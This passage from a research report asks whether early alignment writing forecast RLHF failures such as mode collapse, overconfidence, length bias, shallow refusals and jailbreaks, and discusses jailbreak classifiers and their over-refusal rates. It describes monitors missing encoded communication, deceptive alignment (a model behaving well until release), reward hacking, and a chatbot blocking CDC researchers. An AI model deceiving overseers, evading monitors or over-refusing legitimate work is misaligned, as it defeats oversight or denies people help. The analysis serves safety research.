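*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports Anthropic's tests of its own filters. The company's researchers wrote rules for which content to allow and which to block, used language models to generate examples from these rules, and trained classifiers on the examples. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier version without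 finding a universal jailbreak, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a small classifier checks every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Classification took a fortieth of the compute it would take if a full classifier read everything, and the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

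A form of mismatched generalization also affects classifiers. The UK institute warns that a capable model may understand a language or an encoding that a weaker monitor does not, so an attacker and the model could communicate without the monitor recognizing the harm. A stronger model can therefore be easier to attack if its monitor does not also improve. Timm and colleagues recommend combining checks on the input, the model's reasoning and its output, so that one check can catch what another misses.

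### Harmless requests

A filter could stop every attack by blocking every request, so its success rate means little without its false-alarm rate. Because harmful requests are rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 0.38% of the rest will stop 95 harmful requests and about 3,800 harmless ones. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it would still block about 500 harmless requests.

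Training a model to refuse more often can make it reject many more harmless requests, as happened with Qwen3 8B in Ri and colleagues' tests. Many of the harmless requests in those tests looked dangerous, so the results are only roughly comparable to ordinary use.

A filter may wrongly block people who urgently need an answer. The Next Web reported that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that gives models credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

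The UK institute notes that developers can block a category more safely if it has few legitimate uses. Chemistry has many, and *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a test built around questions where the same answer could support research or an attack. A model cannot always separate the two by reading the text more carefully, because the difference may lie in who is asking. Access control partly solves this problem, since a developer can verify a laboratory's identity and give its staff answers that the public version refuses.

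## Did anyone forecast these problems before 2017?

The best-known alignment texts from before 2017 contain no clear forecast of any of the five failures, though they come close to forecasting most of them. Researchers in machine learning and psychology had come closer on several points while studying other questions.

Few people wrote about alignment then, and they borrowed from each other. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) sets out eight research problems and notes a fair amount of overlap with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, and conversations with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, inspired some of its topics. Mallah's survey (2017), last edited one day after the cut-off, draws heavily on both papers. When several of these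 texts omit the same problem, the shared omission is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the authors had worked independently.

Jessica Taylor, who led the MIRI paper, also listed six potential problems with highly capable systems in a 2016 talk, which appears in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017). They were actions that are hard to evaluate, ambiguous test examples, difficulty imitating human behaviour, difficulty specifying goals about the real world, harmful side effects, and edge cases that technically satisfy a goal. None of the five failures is on her list, although several of her problems are relevant to them.

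### Quantilizers and the KL penalty

Within alignment writing, Taylor's work on "quantilizers" comes closest to explaining why a model's starting distribution is worth keeping. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with a program that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A program that always picks the highest-scoring plan may well pick one that crashes the market. A quantilizer chooses differently:

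1. It starts from a distribution over possible actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. It sorts the actions by how well it expects them to score.
3. It keeps the best-scoring actions that together make up, say, 10% of the starting probability.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their starting probabilities.

No action can become more than ten times as likely as it was at the start. If q is the fraction that the quantilizer keeps, this gives Taylor's guarantee:

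expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the starting distribution

The guarantee covers any cost that is never negative, including costs that nobody thought to put in the score. If a human trader would crash the market once in 100,000 trades, a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% would crash it at most once in 10,000, and one that keeps the top 1% at most once in 1,000. A program that always takes the top-scoring plan has no such limit.

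A quantilizer would also preserve a lot of variety. Suppose a model starts with 1,000 equally likely stories whose rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% chooses evenly among the best 100. The exact solution to the RLHF objective, with β = 0.001, gives 95% of the probability to the best three. But quantilizers can collapse too. In the example of the grey cat, Smoky started with 30% of the probability, so a quantilizer that keeps the top 30% or less would answer Smoky every time.

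The quantilizer and the KL penalty belong to the same mathematical family, as a post on the Alignment Forum, *renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, explains. It considers an agent that maximizes

average score − γ × (distance from a base distribution Q)

and measures the distance by Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable setting called α:

D(P, Q) = 1/(α − 1) × log of the average of (P(x)/Q(x))^(α − 1)

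Here P is the agent's distribution, and the average is over actions the agent takes. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence, and the best distribution is Q(x) × exp(s(x)/γ), rescaled to sum to one, where s(x) is the score. That is the solution to the RLHF objective in different notation. As α goes to infinity, only the largest ratio of P to Q matters, and the best distribution is a quantilizer.

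The post also proposes learning Q from human actions, so that the agent would pursue a high score in a fairly human way. OpenAI later did something similar when it trained a model on human-written answers and then applied RLHF with a KL penalty. The loss of variety can be derived from the post's formula in a line or two, but the post is about a different problem, that an AI might solve a puzzle such as a Sudoku in a way no human would. It probably dates from 2016 or 2017, so it may also be too late to count as a forecast made before 2017.

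RLHF and quantilizers differ most in how they treat rare actions. Suppose a harmful answer starts with a probability of one in a million, and a faulty reward model scores it 1.4 higher than every other answer. With the KL penalty coefficient β at 0.1, the exact RLHF solution gives that answer a probability of about 55%. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% gives it at most one in 100,000. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* considers this kind of guarantee the important part of Taylor's work, since RLHF already keeps a model near its starting point. Taylor proved that no other method offers a better guarantee if you know only that the starting distribution has a limited expected cost.

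MIRI noted that quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated choices. For example, if a chatbot quantilized each token separately and kept the top 10% each time, a three-token phrase could become 1,000 times as likely. Drawing ten complete answers and returning the best one avoids this, because no answer can then become more than ten times as likely. Both methods also need a trustworthy starting distribution. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* shows that a KL penalty can stop being reliable for an advanced agent when the starting model only predicts what a trusted person would do.

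All this work treats ordinary human behaviour as worth keeping because it is safe. MIRI described a quantilizer as "a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer", and Taylor and colleagues wanted systems that achieve a goal pretty well and then stop trying. They mentioned stopping training early as a crude way to do this. A reader could have inferred from the work on quantilizers that hard optimization makes answers more alike, but the authors were worried about strange plans and did not forecast the loss of variety.

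### Copies of a strange optimum

An older thought experiment did end in extreme uniformity. The researcher Bill Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making people smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling faces. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied that a powerful AI would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* uses this case to argue that the highest-scoring solution usually lies at a "weird extreme". In a similar example from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI makes people smile by paralysing their facial muscles.

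Yudkowsky's smiley-face example, in which a learned measure of human happiness leads to endless copies of whatever scores highest, partly resembles mode collapse. But most collapsed chatbots repeat something ordinary, like a rhyming poem or one of 25 familiar jokes, so someone looking for bizarre outputs would have missed the usual form of the problem. Only heavily overtrained models, such as the summarizer that wrote "postponees", settled on anything weird.

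Arbital was an online encyclopedia whose pages on alignment are hard to date. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the project ended in 2017, so its articles were probably written before the 2017 cut-off or soon after it.

### Collapse in other fields

Researchers who trained agents with reinforcement learning already knew about collapse. In a comment on *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, Gwern Branwen pointed out that reinforcement learning has a long history of it and needs hacks to stop it. A common one is the entropy bonus, which pays an agent for spreading its probability over several actions:

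average reward + c × entropy

If two actions earn the same reward, an agent that chooses evenly between them has an entropy of 0.69, and one that picks the same action 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.06. With an entropy bonus weighted by c = 0.01, the even split scores about 0.006 more. Ronald Williams and Jing Peng had used such a bonus by 1991, and DeepMind included one in its A3C algorithm in 2016 to stop agents from settling on one action too early.

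The post Branwen was answering expressed doubt that RLHF needs such hacks. OpenAI had reported that overfitting in an earlier stage led to better human ratings, and Anthropic had suggested that its KL penalty might be unnecessary. Branwen replied that OpenAI had also kept training its model on the original text, which works much like a KL penalty. More recent evidence favours Branwen. *rlvr entropy collapse* (2025) describes research in which the entropy of reasoning models collapsed during reinforcement learning without an explicit entropy or KL term.

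An entropy bonus works badly for text, because the distribution with the most entropy is random words. A KL penalty towards a trained model avoids this problem. *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* recounts that reinforcement learning researchers were already using KL limits for a different purpose by 2015. Trust Region Policy Optimization, from that year, limits how far each update moves an agent from its current behaviour, but many small updates can still take it far from where it began.

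In November 2016, Natasha Jaques and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a model while keeping it close to its original version. They first trained a network to predict the next note in a melody, then rewarded it for following rules of music theory. Part of the reward also came from the original network's predictions, so that the new one would keep what it had learned from real songs. With human ratings in place of the music rules, this would have been much like the last stage of RLHF.

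The term "mode collapse" became familiar from generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network generates images while a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and the generator can succeed by producing the same few convincing images repeatedly. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Branwen's website, compares the loss of variety after RLHF to this problem. The comparison is a good one because both problems have been attributed to scoring outputs one at a time. In 2016, Tim Salimans and colleagues traced the collapse partly to the second network evaluating each image separately, and they changed it to evaluate several at once. In 2022, Christiano attributed the repetitive answers of OpenAI's models to training that rewarded one answer at a time.

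Chatbots were also dull before anyone trained them with RLHF. Jiwei Li and colleagues reported in 2015 that neural conversation models tended to reply "I don't know" whatever people said to them. A bland reply is fairly likely after almost any message, so a model that picks the likeliest reply will often be bland. The researchers instead chose replies by

log P(reply given the message) − λ × log P(reply)

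The second term penalizes replies that are common whatever the input. These models learned from conversations, without ratings, so Li and colleagues' result is a near miss too. It also shows that blandness can come from always choosing the most likely answer, which Christiano later suggested was happening in text-davinci-002.

### Overconfidence without feedback

Taylor and colleagues wrote that "neural networks are notoriously overconfident in their classifications". They illustrated this with a well-known parable about a network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so the network had learned to measure brightness. It would have classified a Soviet tank on a cloudy day as American with the same confidence.

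They wanted systems that would detect such gaps and ask a person. One method they discussed, called "Knows What It Knows" learning, keeps every hypothesis that still seems plausible and answers only when they all give the same answer. Otherwise, it outputs "I don't know." If one hypothesis classified photos by the type of tank and another by brightness, the system would ask about an American tank in bright light because the two hypotheses would give different answers.

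Amodei and colleagues similarly warned that models can make confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. They had seen speech recognizers trained on clean recordings do this on noisy ones, and they imagined a language model that might "output offensive text that it confidently believes is non-problematic".

Both papers came close to forecasting this problem, but they attribute overconfidence to gaps in the training data. After feedback training, models become overconfident even on ordinary exam questions, often when they were well calibrated before. A reader of the 2016 papers would have expected the base model to be overconfident and would have had no reason to suspect the reward. Taylor and colleagues also considered good calibration too weak a goal, since a system that is right 95% of the time could still make a disastrous mistake.

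The scoring argument rests on mathematics that was already old by 2017. Applying it to a system trained on human approval would have produced a real forecast.

### Goodhart's law and long answers

Researchers had good evidence that length impresses people. In 1984 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published an experiment in which students read either three or nine arguments for a new university exam. When students expected the exam not to affect them, nine arguments persuaded them more than three did, even if the arguments were weak. In 2005 Les Perelman, who directed undergraduate writing at MIT, examined sample essays from the new SAT writing test. He concluded that grading them by length alone would give the right score over 90% of the time. Both findings are near misses rather than forecasts, because neither was about training a machine.

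Researchers who did train agents on human ratings found a problem that looks similar to length bias. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, the inventors of TAMER, reported in 2012 that people give more praise than criticism. An agent that maximises the total praise it expects can therefore do better by going round in circles than by finishing its task. TAMER avoids this by pursuing only short-term approval. Length bias has a different cause. A chatbot in RLHF typically receives one score for a complete answer, so it cannot collect extra praise along the way. It writes more only if raters or the reward model favour longer answers.

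*Concrete Problems* came close to describing length bias. Amodei and colleagues discussed training a model to predict human feedback, and they suggested freezing a learned reward function before the agent starts training, as a defence against tampering. Both ideas are part of RLHF. *Concrete Problems* also warned that a learned reward could have "pathologically high values along at least one dimension", and that an agent might exploit this.

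"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes even closer to describing these problems in its example of Goodhart's law. The law states that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose a cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it does more cleaning. If its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, it may use more than it needs, or pour bleach down the drain to look busy. Similarly, a chatbot may pad its answers if longer answers earn more reward.

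Taylor and colleagues described a related example in which a system learns to answer questions. A second network tries to distinguish the system's answers from human ones, and training rewards the system when the second network fails. If the second network can distinguish answers by their grammar but not their content, the system will learn to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are correct. A reward model that scores answers mostly by length should have a similar effect.

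People who think these texts covered length bias can point out that the examples fit it well and that the texts were deliberately general. Amodei and colleagues considered the objection that cases of reward hacking have little in common and simply reflect careless designers. They replied that such cases have general causes, which researchers can work on without predicting every case. A developer who had taken the bleach example seriously would have tracked every easily measured feature that correlated with high ratings, and length would have been among the first.

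The argument against counting Goodhart's law as a forecast is that it would fit almost any outcome. Some reward models favour short answers, and the law explains that as easily as it explains padding, so it gave readers no reason to expect one rather than the other.

This objection is right about length, but it does not rule out every general statement. Research on entropy bonuses applies to reinforcement learning with any reward, yet it still predicts less variety, so a generous scorer could reasonably count it as a forecast. Goodhart's law predicts whether answers will get longer or shorter only when combined with another source, such as the studies of persuasion or essay marking. Anyone who had combined the two would have forecast length bias, but they came from separate fields.

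A strict standard is also fair because Taylor and colleagues met it for another failure. They warned that a system that learns to write novels from human ratings might plagiarize, because copying can be easier than detecting a copy. Three years later, Ziegler and colleagues' summarizer did learn to copy, although its raters seem to have liked the copied sentences. Taylor and colleagues had still identified the behaviour, the training method and a weakness in human judges.

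General warnings can be useful even if they forecast poorly, because they give developers a reason to look for trouble, but they may leave out what matters most in a particular case. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the 2016 categories with real systems and looks for aspects of each case that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

Goodhart's law also explains less about the other failures, because they do not require a gap between the measure and the goal. Variety and calibration can decline even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, and training with a perfect detector of harm could still produce shallow refusals. A warning about gaps between measure and goal would therefore not have led anyone to predict these failures.

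### Recovering from a bad start

The closest thing to a forecast of shallow refusals comes from research on imitation. In 2010 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell studied programs that learn a task, such as steering a car, by copying an expert. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the examples rarely show how to get back from the edge. When the program drifts off course, it is in a situation its training barely covered, so one mistake leads to more.

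Their solution was to let the program drive, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reached, and add those answers to the training data. Recovery training applies the same idea to refusals.

Taylor and colleagues cited the 2010 paper as an example of advanced work on imitating people, but did not raise this problem when discussing it. Amodei and colleagues warned more generally that an agent "not trained on the correct distribution may badly misunderstand its situation". They had in mind changes in the outside world, such as a cleaning robot moving from a factory to an office. They did not point out that, for a chatbot, the unfamiliar situation can be the first five words of its own reply. This report therefore counts neither a forecast nor a near miss for shallow refusals in alignment writing.

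### Attackers and patches

By 2016 researchers knew that attackers could fool trained networks. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had shown in 2013 that changes to an image too small for people to notice can make a network misclassify it. *Breaking things is easy* (2016), posted on the cleverhans blog about machine learning security two weeks before the cut-off, explains that attackers can cause mistakes without access to the training data, "by only perturbing the inputs" when the model is in use.

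Taylor and colleagues added that training on such examples does not solve the problem, because many models will still have others. Chatbot developers later had the same experience when they blocked a public jailbreak and users reworded it. But Taylor and colleagues were concerned about an AI that searches for whatever a classifier scores most highly, not about hostile users. For example, an AI that has to make screwdrivers might make extremely tiny ones.

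Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes repeated patching in more detail. Programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. They add a penalty for that, so it plans to use cocaine. When they penalize all the drugs on a list, it starts looking for a new one. After further patches, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. The article concludes that a set of labelled bad examples is "unlikely to cover and stabilize" everything the AI might try.

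Refusal training can leave gaps because a model may refuse only requests that resemble its training examples. Arbital predicted that patches would be incomplete in this way, but it described an AI that searches for the gaps to reach its own goal. In a jailbreak, users search for them instead, and the model needs no goal of its own.

Christiano replied on the same page that he did not expect anyone to build a system that maximizes something and rules out bad solutions with an improvised penalty, because that approach looked "totally doomed". Training a chatbot to be helpful and also to refuse harmful requests looks a little like such a system. But RLHF learns what people want from their judgements rather than maximizing a goal that someone wrote down, so his prediction was not simply wrong. His October 2016 post "Security and AI alignment" connected the two fields directly.

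Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages, sometimes just by telling it to repeat their words. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. The episode showed that people would attack a chatbot for fun and could do it in plain English. But it too was only a partial precedent, because Tay learned from its users and had no trained refusals of the modern kind for them to get around.

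Adversarial examples, Arbital's argument and Tay covered most of what a forecast of jailbreaks would have needed, and a generous scorer could count the three together as a forecast. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a computer security researcher has since presented his field's history to alignment researchers as a warning.

The table gives the closest text for each failure.

| Failure | Closest text | What it said | What it lacked | Score |
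|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less varied answers | Research on entropy bonuses, 1991 to 2016 | Reinforcement learning can settle on one action too early | Human judgements as the reward | Near miss, or a forecast on a generous reading |
| Less accurate confidence | Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | Neural networks are overconfident | Feedback training as a cause | Near miss |
| Longer answers | Amodei and colleagues, June 2016 | A learned reward can be far too high along one dimension | Any reason to expect that dimension to be length | Near miss |
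| Shallow refusals | Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010 | Programs that copy experts do not learn to recover from mistakes | Language models and refusals | Near miss in machine learning, neither in alignment writing |
| Jailbreaks | cleverhans, December 2016 | Attackers can cause mistakes by changing a model's inputs | Refusals and human feedback | Near miss, or a forecast on a generous reading |

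## Why did alignment theory miss them?

A researcher in 2016 could have predicted three of the five failures, namely lost variety, less accurate confidence and length bias, with the mathematics and data of the time. Shallow refusals and many jailbreaks were harder to predict because they depend on abilities that no language model had yet. An explanation therefore has to cover both why people overlooked the first three failures and why the others were harder to foresee.

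### What a 2016 experiment could have found

Length bias would have been the easiest failure to forecast. Stack Exchange users had been voting on answers for years, and the votes were public. When Singhal and colleagues turned such votes into comparisons in 2023, the longer answer won 59.6% of them. A sample of 1,000 pairs would have been enough to detect this in 2016, because a result that lopsided would come up less than once in a million samples if length made no difference. Researchers could then have predicted that a model trained on such votes would drift toward longer answers, though not how far.

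Somebody could have tested the effect on confidence by training two small image classifiers on the same labelled pictures, one with the log score and the other with a reward for correct guesses. If the scoring argument is right, the second network would put nearly all its probability on one answer when shown a smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Neural networks of the time were often overconfident anyway, so the difference in confidence between the two would have mattered more than the confidence of either one. The experiment could not have covered confidence stated in words, and nobody knew then how well calibrated large language models would be before feedback training.

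Of these failures, lost variety came closest to being tested. For *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained a melody-generating network on a reward and kept a frozen copy of the original. They could have generated 1,000 tunes from each and compared their variety. Korbak and colleagues list later reports that text models lost fluency or variety under reward training, in video captioning in 2017, summarization in 2018, and translation, storytelling and dialogue in 2019.

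Shallow refusals were harder to foresee. A theorist could have worked out that training changes the least certain tokens most. But the failure also depends on a model that can already write a refusal and reliably continues it after the first few words. Text generators in 2016 often became incoherent within a sentence or two.

Some jailbreaks depend on a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which surprised even people in the field. Jacob Steinhardt's *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022) lists this ability as a case of emergence, in which a larger model behaves in a new way that nobody trained it to. In the GPT-3 family, translation from a few examples improved from 5 to 25 on a standard quality score between 100 million and 400 million parameters. A theorist in 2016 could have predicted that training a model both to help and to refuse would create a conflict,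 but it would have been much harder to predict that users could change the model's trained behaviour by putting examples in the prompt.

Doubts that human-feedback training was practical may also have discouraged people from studying how it would fail. In a 2023 retrospective on RLHF research, Paul Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. But these doubts applied equally to all five failures, so they can't explain why some texts came closer than others to forecasting them. The explanation also doesn't apply to Christiano himself, who had been writing about the approach since 2015. He says that by 2017 he expected RLHF to work well on language models and discussed this inside OpenAI, but didn't put it clearly in his public writing. Published texts may therefore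 understate what people had thought of.

### Agents, policies and generative models

One explanation is that theorists pictured an agent with a goal, for which variety has no value. A language model is instead a generative model, meant to reproduce a range of texts. Korbak and colleagues make the mathematical side of this argument. Reinforcement learning treats the model it trains as a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and if reward is the only objective, no policy beats one that always gives the top-scoring answer. Someone who starts from this result will consider a model successful when it repeats its best answer.

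Korbak and colleagues distinguish this problem from two that theorists already knew about, failure to explore and faulty rewards. It would remain even if the model could try every possible text. They concede that for a task like translation, a user may want only the best version. Even then, the spread of answers is useful because it shows how uncertain the model is, and comparing many candidate translations often works better than taking the most likely one.

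The same assumption explains why theorists overlooked calibration. When "yes" has the highest expected reward, a policy is right to give it a probability of 100%, so nobody would interpret that probability as a belief.

Theorists also had particular kinds of AI in mind. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* describes three that early writers debated at length in the 2010s: an agent that pursues a built-in goal, a genie that carries out orders and an oracle that answers questions. In the essay it discusses, janus, who also wrote about mode collapse, argues that a language model is none of these and is closer to a simulator, which can produce many characters with different aims. The older picture lasted for some time. Rohin Shah, who joined the field in late 2017, recalls thinking of the problem as constructing a utility function for an AI to optimize, a view he now considers clearly wrong.

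An agent that wanted to avoid harm would stop when it noticed that it had begun a harmful answer, and it would still want to avoid harm if the request were reworded. The agent picture may therefore also have made shallow refusals and jailbreaks harder to imagine, though this is an inference that neither Korbak and colleagues nor Astral Codex Ten makes. The picture does not explain why theory missed the length problem, since an agent can have a reason to talk too much as easily as too little.

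Some researchers did have a base model to compare with, so the related claim that theorists had none is only partly right. Jaques and colleagues had one for music. In 2016 Google Brain researchers were also training large language models, but they valued these mainly as parts of speech recognition and translation systems. Nobody was using such a model to get twenty different story ideas, so nobody would have noticed if training had cut the number to two.

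### Raters with steady tastes

Length bias needs a different explanation because it starts with the human raters. The rater models used in feedback training allowed for random mistakes but not for a consistent preference for long, confident or familiar answers. This explanation is inferred from the models' formulas, not taken from a retrospective.

Random mistakes by raters do little lasting damage. Suppose raters who judged only content would choose answer A over answer B 55% of the time. If they answer at random in a tenth of cases, A's share falls to 54.5%, and with enough comparisons a reward model will still put A first. But suppose B is longer, and its length adds 0.41 to the log-odds that raters choose it, as in the earlier example of a 60 to 40 preference. A's share then falls to 45%. The reward model will put B first, and more data will reinforce that error.

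Agreement between raters doesn't show whether their errors are random or shared. In two early projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, hired raters agreed with the researchers 77% and 63% of the time. A taste that everybody shared would raise these figures, so they don't measure noise alone.

Theorists did consider one kind of systematic error, in which a capable system fools its judges. Taylor and colleagues devoted one of their eight research topics, "informed oversight", to judging a system that may know more than its overseer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) retells a standard example from an early experiment with human feedback. A simulated robot was supposed to grab a ball, but it learned to put its claw between the ball and the camera, and the raters thought it had succeeded. Watching from another angle would have corrected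 their mistake, but a better view may not help a rater who prefers seven sentences to one, because that rater may already have seen everything correctly.

A more recent model of raters still leaves this out. *RLHS* (2025) assumes that people judge an answer by its "foresight value", the benefit they expect from it, and that the AI's own words may have distorted this expectation. It proposes simulating what happens next and collecting feedback in hindsight. A customer might be pleased when a shop's chatbot recommends a laptop, for instance, but less pleased after learning that the laptop lacks the promised port. Hindsight would help with false promises. It might also reduce padding if people saw that the extra text had been no use to them, but it would not stop them from simply liking thorough answers.

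Raters' consistent preferences explain excessive length well. They also partly explain how models express confidence in words and, because raters like familiar text, why outputs lose variety. They can't fully explain either problem, since both variety and confidence can suffer even when raters make no mistakes. They are hardly needed to explain shallow refusals and jailbreaks.

### Reasoning from the best possible score

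In thought experiments about AI, people often work out what behaviour would earn the highest reward, then assume that training will produce it. Steinhardt's *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* (2022) works through an example called deceptive alignment. Suppose a model has a goal that differs from what its developers reward, and that it plans perfectly. If it pursues its own goal during training, training will change it. Its best plan is therefore to behave as the developers want until they release it, and then pursue its own goal.

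Steinhardt, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*, at first thought this argument was crazy. He later took it more seriously but still had several doubts. A model that really shares its developers' goals also gets a perfect training score, so the score can't determine which of the two models training will produce. That depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that score just as well.

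The point also fits refusals closely, though Steinhardt does not discuss them. Two models that refuse every harmful request in training would get the same score, even if one has learned only to open with "I cannot" and the other would also break off a harmful answer halfway through. Training tends to produce the first model, because almost all of the possible improvement in score comes from changing the opening.

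Even the exact solution to the RLHF objective would have led a theorist to the wrong prediction, that trained models would abandon harmful answers they had already begun. Suppose the starting model abandons 5% of harmful answers partway through, and an abandoned answer gets 0.5 more reward than a finished one. With a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.1, the optimal model would abandon 89% of them. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, because the model soon begins too few harmful answers to learn to abandon them.

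By contrast, the failures of variety and confidence both follow from maximising the reward. Theorists who reasoned about reward maximisation could have predicted them, but did not apply that reasoning to a model that writes text. Maximising the reward also produces longer answers if the reward favours length. Neglect of how training works therefore can't explain why theorists missed these three failures. It may partly explain why they missed jailbreaks, because rewarding answers to the training prompts doesn't determine how a model will respond to unfamiliar ones.

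### Which adversary?

Early alignment writing often discussed adversaries, but the adversary was usually the AI. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* takes up Stuart Russell's comparison of AI safety with building bridges that stay up, and argues that getting an AI slightly wrong is as though the bridge itself might start looking for weaknesses that would bring it down. A commenter on the post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's advice to make niceness the first line of defence instead of relying on defeating a superintelligent opponent. On this view, the main task is to avoid creating an adversary, and an outsider who attacks the AI by typing a clever message receives little attention.

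Other writers left attackers to a neighbouring field. In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues defined their subject as accidents, meaning unintended harm from poor design. Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) still listed robustness and alignment as separate problems. Steinhardt and John Schulman worked on both papers, so the separation was a division of labour among people who knew about both problems. Jailbreaks involve both, because an attacker supplies the input but the weakness comes from alignment training.

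Christiano was an exception. In October 2016 he argued that security problems and problems of controlling AI were basically the same, and that the technical difficulties would probably show up first in a security context. Jailbreaks roughly followed that course. In the comments, Wei Dai hoped that controlling AI would not require systems to withstand adversarial inputs, and doubted that testers could find every weakness before a smarter attacker did. Christiano thought the only viable option was adversarial training, in which testers look for inputs that cause failures and developers train on them. His post strengthens the case that jailbreaks were forecast, on a generous reading, but he didn't identify refusals learned from human feedback as what attackers would defeat.

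The focus on AI as the adversary explains little about why theory missed the other failures, and it should even have helped people predict the one involving length. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) warns that a main system may exploit a helper, especially when the helper supplies the main system's training signal, as a reward model does. The essay adds that the adversary may be just the ordinary training algorithm. This reasoning, like the bleach example in *Concrete Problems*, could have led someone to the length failure. The focus only partly explains why theory missed shallow refusals, because attackers exploit them by supplying the start of an answer, but fine-tuning on harmless summaries can also expose them without an attacker.

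### Problems outside the field's purpose

Many theorists were looking for failures that get worse as AI becomes more capable and that could end in catastrophe, which would have excluded a problem like a chatbot telling the same 25 jokes. Christiano's *AI alignment topics*, an undated call for proposals, offered money for work on unintended effects of AI that pose an existential risk "rather than causing short-term problems". In a 2016 talk published by MIRI, Jessica Taylor also limited her list to highly capable systems, although she thought these might have a lot in common with the machine learning of the time.

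Some researchers even worried that work on everyday failures could do harm. In an online discussion of how to stop robots from breaking vases, one warned that a large literature on such methods might make things worse if the methods failed for very intelligent systems. Others took this as a milder request for solutions that would keep working for such systems.

This explanation fits the failures of variety, confidence and length well. It fits refusals less well, since developers rely on them to keep people from getting help with biological weapons, which are a catastrophic risk. Theorists might answer that they were concerned with harm the AI's designers didn't intend, not with deliberate misuse. *Concrete Problems* fits the explanation even less well, because it was a practical agenda, with examples such as cleaning robots and speech recognizers, and it missed length bias too.

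Ngo and colleagues suggest another cause. They write that most earlier arguments about the risks of advanced AI used abstract concepts, particularly from classical AI, without grounding them in modern machine learning. They add that writers who discussed deep learning did so very informally and engaged little with its research. Ngo and colleagues were explaining why arguments about catastrophe needed a firmer basis, and were not discussing the five failures.

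The record from 2016 gives their view some support. The alignment texts that came closest to forecasting these failures, by Amodei and colleagues and by Taylor and colleagues, were also the ones that engaged most with machine learning. But engagement wasn't enough. Ngo and colleagues analysed RLHF in detail when ChatGPT was already in use, and the three dangers they derived were reward hacking by models that understand their own situation, misaligned internal goals and the pursuit of power. They also expected a model trained with RLHF to benefit from "knowing what it knows", because this would help it give well-calibrated answers. That is true only if training rewards calibration, and rewarding correct answers alone discourages it. Their conclusions seem to have depended at least as much on what they were looking for as on what they knew.

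### Do the misses count against the theory?

People close to early alignment theory can defend it by saying that they seldom claimed to know how progress would look. In a 2023 exchange on LessWrong, a writer from MIRI said the institute mostly made no predictions about the path to superintelligence because "the journey is harder to predict than the destination". People could use physics to predict that a probe would one day reach the Moon without knowing what rockets would be like in five years. The writer also admitted that MIRI had wrongly predicted that adding computing power without deep new insights was unlikely to be what got AI there.

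Critics reply that a theory that is vague about everything we can observe shouldn't be trusted about what we can't. One wrote that "anything can happen before the explosion" is a vulnerability in a theory, not a strength. The argument rests on Bayes' rule. Suppose that under one theory answers are equally likely to get longer or shorter, while under a rival theory they have a 90% chance of getting longer. If answers do get longer, the odds in favour of the rival rise by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Five independent successes of this kind raise the odds about nineteenfold.

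Defenders of classical alignment theory argued that it and its rivals made the same predictions about the near future, so the evidence that could distinguish them had not yet arrived. They also argued that the theory concerned AI at or beyond human level, so missing problems in weaker systems did not discredit it, just as misjudging a chess position does not discredit a theory of good moves in Go. Counting the misses against the theory also requires a rival that made its predictions in advance, and no such rival for these five failures appears in the alignment writing of 2016.

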